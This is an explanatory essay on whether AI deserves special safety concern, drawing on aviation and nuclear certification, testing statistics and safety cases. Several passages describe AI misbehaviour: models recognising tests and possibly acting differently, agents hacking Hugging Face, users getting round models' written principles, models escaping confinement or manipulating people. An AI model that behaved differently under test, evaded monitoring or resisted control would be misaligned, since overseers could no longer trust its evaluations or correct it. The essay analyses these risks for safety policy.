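# Why AI is singled out for safety concern among hazardous technologies and natural hazards

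## The objection and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. It covers harms already on record, such as fraud with AI-generated content, and harms that have never happened, such as human extinction, the worst case that people in the field discuss. AI now has safety institutions of its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, and counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models.

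The best-known attempt to place AI among other hazards is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not explain why AI belongs on that list or why so many other dangerous things do not.

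### The argument in four steps

One objection to giving AI this place starts from ordinary life. People share streets with strangers, keep large dogs and drive old cars, and no certificate vouches for the good conduct of any of them. Certification here means a finding by a recognised body that something meets a stated safety standard for a stated use; in some industries the standard is a number, such as a maximum rate of failure. In numbered steps the objection runs:

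1. People single out AI for safety concern because nobody can certify it safe.
2. Nobody can certify many people, animals and other technologies safe either.
3. Like cases call for like treatment.
4. Singling out AI is therefore arbitrary.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gave three other sceptical arguments this treatment because they found that such arguments get plenty of press coverage but little academic scrutiny. The one closest to the certification objection is the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. Since society has reason to curb those failings anyway, the argument goes, AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. People who make either argument place AI in a familiar class and then ask why one member of that class should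 get special treatment.

Concern about AI can be arbitrary and still be warranted. A parent who worries about one busy road and ignores an equally busy one is inconsistent, but both roads are dangerous. People could become consistent either by relaxing about AI or by growing stricter about everything else. A critic who wants them to relax must therefore also argue that society's present tolerance of uncertified people, animals and machines is about right.

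### Hazard, risk and three terms from AI

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as an icy doorstep. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps an official vocabulary for governments. Its *Hazard* entry covers earthquakes, venomous wildlife, dam failures and nuclear radiation, but not armed conflict. This excludes nuclear war, one of the two dangers that the 2023 Statement compares with AI. Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes nuclear war because it covers any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Safety engineers start by listing a system's hazards, which is hard to do for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting), notes that it remains unclear which hazardous events to list for the most capable AI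 systems.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The same ice carries little risk outside an empty cottage and much more outside a clinic for elderly patients. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* calls the two factors that differ here exposure (who and what is in the way of the hazard) and vulnerability (how easily it hurts them). Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, which is useful but can also mislead. A one-in-ten yearly chance of one death and a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, but only the million deaths could overwhelm a country's capacity to recover.

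Writers on AI use *catastrophic risk* to mean the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or the world. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate using these terms interchangeably, which makes it easy for one side to refute a claim the other never made.

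*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term covers the newest version of a chatbot that can draft letters, plan meals and repair spreadsheets, but not a spam filter. Usage varies, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also counts leading models in specialised domains, as well as robots and other systems built on frontier models. It sets no fixed threshold of computing power, so what counts as frontier changes with the technology.

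An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a browser. For example, an agent asked to book a weekend away might compare trains, fill in the booking form and pay. There is no sharp limit on how much supervision a system can have and still be called an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, whereas the World Internet Conference's definition refers to relatively little human intervention during the task.

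*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a user tells an agent to reduce the number of unread emails to zero, and the agent does so by deleting them all, which makes the user furious. Most of the literature on misalignment concerns far worse outcomes, but the term also covers cases like this one, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the same point about harms short of catastrophe.

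### Two ways to answer

Someone who thinks AI does deserve separate concern can deny premise 1, the claim that the concern rests on a missing certificate. There is good evidence for this denial. The 2023 Statement does not mention certification, and some of the most alarmed writers on AI reject the demand for proof. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis about superhuman AI, has a page called *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which explains why a proof about an AI could never guarantee what the AI does in the world. The page's example is rowhammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory. Suppose an engineer proves from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter memory cell 2. An attacker rapidly changes cells 1 and 3, on either side of it, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2 anyway. The proof was valid for the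 diagram, but the diagram left out this effect. If a proof cannot guarantee how even a memory chip behaves, the lack of one can hardly be what sets AI apart, and these writers must have some other reason for alarm.

Still, premise 1 reflects a real concern. Bengio and colleagues list among the main developments since early 2025 that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If someone's main worry about AI is that nobody can check it, they hold something close to premise 1 and need a different answer to the critic.

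That answer accepts premise 1 but disputes that the cases are alike. Premise 3 is a principle of consistency that almost nobody rejects, but it applies only when two cases match in the respects that matter, and the lack of a certificate is only one similarity. For example, no authority certifies hamsters or tigers as safe, but a town that bans only tigers isn't being arbitrary, because tigers are more dangerous.

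Swoboda and colleagues take this route against the Argument from Human Frailty. They argue that treating AI risk as a mere subclass of technological risk ignores "profound differences" between AI and most other technologies. Their example is that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. They acknowledge that this example is conditional on such a system posing an existential risk. The difference would matter a great deal, but the example leaves open whether it is real.

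### What makes a difference relevant

AI differs from a dog, a surgeon and a volcano in many ways, most of which don't affect safety. A difference is relevant if it changes the likelihood or size of the harm, or people's ability to reverse the harm or control its source. For example, a tiger's strength is relevant, unlike its stripes, because it increases the harm the tiger can do.

Policy for other hazards already follows much the same pattern. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends rules for a particular technology only where rules that apply across technologies are impossible or impractical. It gives nuclear safety as an example, because contamination and meltdowns do severe and irreversible damage. The World Internet Conference uses similar criteria to choose responses to AI, and those criteria don't depend on AI being the source of the harm.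 It puts prompt containment first for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, preset thresholds, and a retained option to shut the system down for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse.

Novelty alone fails the test, because harmless things can also be new. A new hazard often has a short record, which makes its likelihood hard to estimate, but then the concern is about the short record, and the critic can ask how much that matters. Strangeness fails more clearly because it describes the observer's reaction, and the economist Robin Hanson has likened some fear of AI to prejudice for that reason.

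Appeals to novelty can also make society more lenient towards AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) criticises what it calls AI exceptionalism, the habit of treating AI as distinctive enough to warrant exceptional governance, waivers of liability and delayed accountability. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The paper argues that calling the agents "rogue" made a company's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behaviour and drew attention away from ordinary questions of corporate responsibility and product safety. This warning is sound, but it does not show that the agents' autonomy was irrelevant to the harm, since a company can be fully responsible for a hazard that is also unusually hard to control.

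A relevant difference may also count in AI's favour. Unlike earthquakes, AI systems exist only if people choose to build them. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer, "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans would not simply notice the danger and turn the machines off. Both remarks are relevant because they concern controllability. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still intervene once a superintelligence existed, because it could manipulate them and find resources without their help.

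Whether a property sets AI apart also depends on what AI is compared with. Software can copy itself, which distinguishes AI from surgeons but hardly from viruses. People most often cite scale, autonomy and generality as the properties that set AI apart, so AI has to be compared on each one with people, animals, natural hazards and weapons. Scale is the number of copies, users and actions through which one system can have effects, and the speed of those effects. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps without a human approving each one. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which a system is competent.

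### Different, larger, or more deserving of attention

Even after identifying a relevant difference between AI and other hazards, people on both sides shift between three claims: that AI is a different *kind* of hazard, that it is a *larger* hazard, and that it deserves more attention *at the margin*, meaning that the next hour or pound should go to AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows how easy it is to shift from one claim about AI risk to another. The Statement's call to make extinction risk from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war is a claim about attention. The release's headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. The organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, then says that AI requires the same level of effort as the world has put into nuclear risk. This is a claim about total effort, and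 it doesn't follow from either of the others without further assumptions.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who signed the Statement, separated these claims within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he denied that AI threatens human extinction and said he should have paid more attention to that word before signing. He did group AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He mostly doubted that AI is a new kind of hazard, and quoted his 2018 book to argue that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of the risks of robot soldiers in existing autonomous weapons. So a person can deny that AI is a very new kind of hazard, rank it among the largest hazards, and want more work on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,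 which presents AI as likely to behave like earlier technologies, also allows for catastrophic risk.

The other combinations are coherent too. A hazard can be new in kind and small, like an unfamiliar toxin in a single laboratory. A small hazard of a familiar kind can still be the one where a little more effort would do the most good. Let R(e) be the expected harm that remains when society puts effort e into a hazard. One hazard is larger than another if its R(e) is higher at present levels of effort, but it deserves more attention at the margin if its −R′(e), the harm that a little more effort would remove, is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and an extra million pounds would prevent two of them, while a neglected hazard causes 100 and the same million would prevent five. The neglected hazard should get the million, though it is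 a tenth of the size. A critic could therefore accept that AI is the largest hazard and still oppose more spending on it, if nobody knows how to spend the money usefully.

Timing also matters to the marginal question. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked the signatories whether extinction from AI was as urgent as an ongoing pandemic and a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those who led companies should shut down their data centres at once. They supposed instead that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance, and they concluded that more urgent harms from AI deserved more weight. Their conclusion depends on a 2023 estimate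 of how far off runaway AI was, which has to be revised as systems improve. It also assumes that the two concerns compete for attention to some extent. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this, since concern about present harms had held steady or grown as talk of extinction spread, though they allow that the two can still conflict in particular choices, such as what to fix first in a training dataset.

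## What safety certification shows and why AI lacks it

The objection's first premise is that nobody can certify AI safe. When regulators certify a machine, they find that its risk, for a stated use and under stated conditions, is below a level they accept. They don't promise that nothing will go wrong: certified airliners sometimes crash, and a crash alone doesn't show that the regulator was wrong to certify them. How much AI lacks therefore depends on how regulators choose such levels and how a manufacturer shows that a machine meets them.

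### What regulators accept in aviation and nuclear power

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The manufacturer lists the ways the systems could fail and grades each *failure condition* by the severity of its effects. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. A fault that slightly increases the crew's workload may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

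It is easy to mistake this figure for the permitted chance of a crash. In fact it applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, for reasons that go back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

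10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

One of the strictest numerical standards in engineering is thus based partly on a round-number guess. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it has other requirements too. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. A design whose calculated probability of failure meets the standard still doesn't comply if experience shows that the failure can happen. The safety finding also covers only aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability, because evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios for calculating one.

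British nuclear regulation uses bands of risk that apply to industrial hazards generally. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set them out in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups. In between, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and people tolerate the rest for the sake of jobs, electricity and other benefits. For comparison, the background risk of death is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

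The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) restates these bands and sets separate levels for accidents that kill 100 people or more. A site's yearly risk of such an accident is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000, and inspectors should stop seeking improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million. Neither regulator treats its numbers as law. HSE calls them guidelines to be applied with common sense, and ONR traces its accident targets partly to arguments at public inquiries about what level of risk is acceptable. Where to draw that line is a social decision, even when engineers can estimate the risk.

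### How much testing a bound needs

The simplest way to show that a machine rarely fails is to run it many times and count. Suppose that it fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a machine with a rate of p or worse would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

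n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This means a machine with a higher failure rate would have less than about a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular machine is below the limit also depends on what the engineer believed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

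Under this rule, very low failure rates are almost impossible to demonstrate by testing alone. To support a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years in the air for one aircraft. Manufacturers instead support such rates by reasoning about the design. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, and people can measure a rate of one in 100,000. This reasoning fails if one cause can disable both systems, so the FAA's guidance includes several kinds of analysis specifically to check whether failures assumed to be independent really are.

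In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the testing rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

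In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) reduced the figure to 69 million miles by counting evidence from before the road test. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from an assessor's existing confidence that the car meets an engineering goal and updates that confidence as the miles accumulate. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible fatality rate, which few assessors could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, in this case 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. It then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

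With no deaths on the record, that worst case comes down to two possible cars. One only just meets the goal, with a rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and has a 90% probability. The other is only just worse than a human driver, with a rate p of about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and has a 10% probability. The odds on the safer car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds slightly towards the safer car, and n such miles multiply them by e^((p − ε)n). The required distance is therefore

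n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

So the road test only has to double the odds, because the assessor is already confident that the goal is met. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence in the same goal begins at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles of testing, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The result then depends on whether 90% is a reasonable starting confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing it on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Much of the confidence could come from a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop without relying on machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers, argues that nobody would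 develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is unrealistic to assume no knowledge of its safety before the first mile. This seems right for cars, but the method requires less testing when starting confidence is higher, so a developer who is wrongly sure of its design will accept a test that is too short.

The quality of the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car's planned move is safe and can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a danger. They found that if the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

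### A driverless fleet with a long record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven about the distance that RAND calculated was needed. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June, the mileage it lists by city totaled about 271 million, and the reduction in such crashes was 95%, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. That implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

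Waymo's 271 million miles nearly match the total in RAND's test but don't complete it. Kalra and Paddock's figure is for miles without any death, in cars whose failure rate stays constant, while Waymo's comparison combines serious and fatal injuries. Including serious injuries makes the comparison more informative, because they are much more common than deaths and a difference shows up after far fewer miles. The figures come from Waymo, though Quartz (2026) reported that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Quartz also reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record is little evidence of how they would perform on a farm track in snow.

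This success complicates the critic's argument. Waymo's cars rely on machine learning, yet evidence about their safety has accumulated much as it does for other machines, so being AI doesn't by itself make a system impossible to assess. But a driverless taxi has only one job, and crashes are easy to recognise and count.

### Where frontier AI strains the method

The 3/n rule assumes that the machine under test is the machine in use. Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal as a finalised version operating in unchanging conditions, but acknowledge that car makers usually update the software during testing. In their 2020 paper, they handle a major update by asking what the assessor believes about how the new version's failure rate compares with the old one's. In aviation, a manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft must at least determine how the change affects the existing safety assessment.

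Frontier developers replace their models often, and a model's behaviour can also change while the model itself stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. If a model passes 300,000 tests without a failure, the rule supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. But if the developer then gives the model access to email, there is no settled way to decide how many of those tests still count, and if none of them do, n returns to zero.

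Tests must also resemble actual use. A thousand trials on dry roads show little about how a car handles ice. A general-purpose model has no single defined use, so nobody can list all the conditions to test. Attackers also don't send typical requests. A failure rate of one in a million is reassuring if requests arrive at random, but much less so if someone is searching for a request that causes a failure and can then send it repeatedly.

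Another problem is that a model may be able to tell a test from real use. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Such awareness need not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the test results describe only how the model behaves in tests, and more tests of the same kind won't help. The run shows that training can produce this awareness quickly, which fits with what Bengio and colleagues reported about models distinguishing tests from real use, but a single experimental run can't show how common it is among released models.

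In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Its engineers had added the software deliberately, and an investigator who examined the code could find the part responsible. When an AI model learns to recognise tests during training, there may be no such part to find.

The opacity of AI systems removes the main alternative to testing.

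Aircraft makers reach the one-in-a-billion target by reasoning from the parts of a design to the behaviour of the whole. Developers of a frontier model choose its training data and procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can yet work out from them what the model will do in a new situation. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2019 that engineers could not prove a machine-learning design correct, despite intense research. Without a design to inspect, an assessor also has little basis for starting at 90% confidence, and the Bayesian method then requires more testing instead of less.

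Aviation regulators already certify systems that no single person fully understands, though these are less opaque than AI. In 1998 an FAA working group raised the concern that methods for simple systems might not cover complex, software-heavy ones. The FAA and manufacturers added checks on how engineers specify, build and verify such systems. The FAA also accepts that nobody can feasibly analyse every component of a modern microcircuit, and allows manufacturers to compensate with more pessimistic assumptions. But somebody wrote the requirements for each function of the aircraft's software, and inspectors can trace the software back to them. No comparable document specifies most of a trained model's abilities.

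### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Frontier developers have no certificate to aim for, so they rely partly on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels, High and Critical, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development.

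A threshold is based on what a system could do, so nobody has to estimate how often it will do it, which is the hardest part of certification. ONR similarly says that nuclear inspectors may concentrate primarily on the hazard where it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. But a threshold only determines when precautions begin, not whether they are enough, and careless testing may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. The developer also usually sets the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it, whereas certification depends on a recognised body.

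A *safety case* is an attempt to answer the question that a threshold leaves open. British nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their licence. ONR describes it as a trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence, and says the operator should own it, keep it up to date and write it so that others can review it independently. The operator should also disclose uncertainty and offset it with cautious assumptions. ONR adds that producing a safety case "does not by itself ensure the safety of an installation", because staff still have to carry out what it requires.

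For AI, the main claim might be that a coding agent with certain permissions poses an acceptably low risk of causing a major cyberattack. A developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, and support this with tests. If the model has the skill, the developer could argue that monitoring and restricted access would stop an attack, and support this by having a team try to defeat them. Or it could argue that the model would not attempt an attack, which is the hardest claim to support if the model may recognise that it is being tested. The format requires a developer to state which argument it relies on, so a reviewer knows which argument to scrutinise.

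Safety cases are more flexible than the 3/n rule because they can combine test results with design evidence and limits on use, but they can't make up for evidence that nobody has. Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and address narrow systems, and that emerging practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. A nuclear safety case also goes to a regulator that can withhold a licence. A developer that approves its own safety case goes through the same reasoning without that check.

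### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

The operator of a nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator that a meltdown is extremely unlikely in any given year. Some heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI at 10% or more, and they continue to build it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the standard for AI should be at least as strict as the nuclear one, because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.

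A 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 1 in 190 a year. That is more than 500 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year that Britain's ONR sets for accidents that kill 100 people or more, even without accounting for how many more people would die.

One objection is that the two numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers calculate a reactor's failure rate from records of how pumps and valves fail and an analysis of how those failures combine, whereas the 10% is somebody's opinion. No AI system has caused an extinction, there is no agreed list of the steps that would lead to one, and when two experts differ by a factor of a thousand, no data can settle who is closer. Regulators also limit which risks their own figures apply to. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and HSE warns that its criterion for accidents with many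 deaths may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

I think this defeats the arithmetic but leaves much of the argument standing.

If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI, nobody can show that it is below 1 in a million, and nuclear rules require the operator to show safety. Where uncertainty calls for precaution, HSE may also focus more on a hazard's consequences than on their likelihood. The critic's best answer is that this reasoning presupposes a hazard. Everyone agrees that a reactor core holds enough radioactive material to kill people, but the two sides dispute whether any AI system could cause extinction, and assigning the burden of proof doesn't settle that dispute.

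Critics can also reply that safety rules elsewhere followed experience of harm, and that rules written before any such experience may guard against the wrong thing. The Concorde figure began with an actual accident rate. HSE set its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at 1 in 5,000 a year, based on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Britain began licensing adventure activity centres in 1996, after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993.

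The Lyme Bay case supports this reply less than it first seems to. HSE notes that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing is normally for activities that could endanger large numbers of people. Public concern drove the decision to license, which the measured death rate would not have justified. The larger problem is that people can learn from an accident only if someone survives it. Regulators can adjust after fraud or intrusions by AI agents, as they did after aircraft accidents, but not after extinction. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously therefore has to accept some rules based on argument and smaller warning signs.

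None of this requires mathematical proof, and few serious advocates of AI safety demand it as a condition of release. Russell asks for evidence that the probability of disaster is very low, as nuclear operators have to show. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the demand for proof outright, for the reason its memory-chip example illustrates. Researchers who pursue proofs, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*, want a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe and a way to verify that the AI's behaviour meets it. The guarantee is only as good as the model and the statement. It is hard to state "do not harm anyone" as precisely as "do not exceed this speed", so proof is most useful for small parts with narrow jobs, such as the backup unit that stops a driverless car.

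## Why people and animals are accepted without certification

The second premise of the certification objection is that nobody can certify people or animals safe either, and much in human history supports it. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie count wars, genocides, the extinction of other species, school shootings and weapons of mass destruction among the products of human intelligence. They point out that human intelligence put civilisation at risk long before anyone built artificial intelligence. The Second World War alone killed more than 50 million people. Parents take newborn babies home without a safety certificate, so a critic can fairly ask why software should need one.

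Surgeons, pilots and drivers have to pass tests to get a license, but the tests measure competence at a task. A driving examiner doesn't try to find out whether the candidate will one day deliberately drive into a crowd. No authority certifies anyone's character, so something else must explain why it is reasonable to sit next to a stranger on a train.

### Layers of protection against dangerous people

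Baldi, a computer scientist, and Segerie, who works at an AI safety centre in Paris, attribute human survival to overlapping protections. Some of these evolved, and people added the rest. Each has a counterpart that AI developers already use or might build.

| Layer | Among people | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Innate empathy and aversion to harming others | Model designs with a built-in ethical component |
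| Parental | Example, guidance, reward and punishment in childhood | Selected training data and training on human feedback |
| Moral | A short list of principles, such as the Ten Commandments | "Constitutional AI", a short list of written principles |
| Social | People watch those they deal with and expect reasons from them | AI agents that monitor other agents, and models that explain their reasoning |
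| Legal | Detailed laws and professional codes | Detailed laws for AI, which a system could look up when relevant |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Monitoring, confinement and kill switches |

Several layers of restraint can stop a man from killing his aunt to inherit her house. Most nephews find the thought revolting. Many of the others have learned from their parents, or from a commandment, that murder is wrong. A nephew who learned neither may still hesitate because a neighbour has noticed his visits, because the law would stop him inheriting and because the police would probably catch him. If each of six layers would stop nine people in ten on its own, and the layers worked independently, one person in a million would get past them all. Real layers are less independent, since a violent home can damage both a child's conscience and respect for the law.

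Some of the AI counterparts work much better than others. Developers control a model's training data much more finely than parents control what a child sees and hears, which may give AI an advantage. Nobody yet knows how to build a moral sense into a model. Like other rules, written principles are hard to make both complete and unambiguous, and users still find prompts that get round them. Baldi and Segerie describe these principles as mostly part of a model's instructions, but Anthropic, which introduced constitutional AI in 2022, uses them in training, where the model criticises and revises its own answers.

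Chatbots' explanations are also unreliable, because the reasoning they write out often doesn't match the process that produced their answers. Lie detectors for language models remain fragile. Baldi and Segerie are more hopeful about looking inside the models, because researchers can run far more controlled experiments on an artificial network than on a living brain. Enforcement by confinement, as in a prison, depends on knowing what the prisoner can do. Developers who confine a model need to know whether it could escape or copy itself, but they have no reliable way to put an upper limit on what it can do.

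Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that neither nature nor nurture has fully solved the problem of dangerous people. They suggest that the problem may be too hard, or that perhaps nobody should solve it completely, because people need to be able to fight new enemies, possibly including AI. The second explanation applies to AI only if somebody wants AI systems that can fight back.

Baldi and Segerie also acknowledge limits to the comparison. Brains and AI models may work on different principles. A child learns facts and morals together over roughly twenty years, whereas a developer first trains a general model and then aligns it, all in about a year. Developers can also copy a finished model exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. For these reasons, Baldi and Segerie want safety research specific to AI as well as methods borrowed from human society. Their comparison therefore poorly supports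 the view that AI needs no safety research of its own.

This account of human survival is plausible but untested, because it describes the layers without measuring what each contributes. A simpler explanation for most of history is that nobody had a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Governments also carried out the worst killings of the twentieth century largely through armies, police forces and officials, who are supposed to supply the legal and enforcement layers. Those layers protect society much better from individual murderers than from a government that kills.

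### The conditions that keep individuals in check

The layers also rely on human characteristics that nobody designed. People have roughly equal power, reproduce slowly, die, depend on one another and fear punishment. As long as these hold, other people can usually stop a dangerous individual before the damage spreads far.

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes began his political theory by arguing that people are equal in power, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that people have never shared one set of goals, and that some of them would make frightening dictators if they became superintelligent and answered to nobody. In his view, people coexist partly because checks and balances stop anyone from gaining that much power. He concludes that the fear of an AI with complete power is partly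 a fear of anyone with complete power. He finds little comfort in this, because AI might upset the balance.

No one has ever controlled all of humanity, and people disagree about why. One explanation is that no one has been able to. If so, people are safe to live among only while they lack power, and the same may be true of AI. The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants such power enough to take the risks, because extra wealth and influence matter less the more a person already has. Someone with $10 million has little reason to gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion. In that case, people are safe largely because of their motives, and AI's safety may depend on whether it would have similar ones. There have been enough would-be conquerors to suggest that inability is a large part of the explanation.

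Most AI systems in use today pass this test, since a chatbot that drafts letters can't overpower anyone, but a superintelligent system would fail it by definition. Much of the disagreement about equality of power is therefore about whether and when such systems will exist.

Slow reproduction gives society time to absorb new people. Children spend many years smaller and weaker than the adults around them, and each year's newborns are a small fraction of the population that will teach them. An AI developer can train a new model in about a year and then run many copies of it. One of Carlsmith's readers objects that ordinary population growth also fills the world with beings whose values differ from one's own and reduces each person's share of power, yet few people think that 8 billion neighbours are worse for them than 800 million. The reader suggests that an argument against AI is flawed if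 it applies equally to babies. This is a good objection to the claim that different values alone make newcomers dangerous. But the reader also allows that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or united against people. A long childhood among humans helps make those outcomes less likely with babies.

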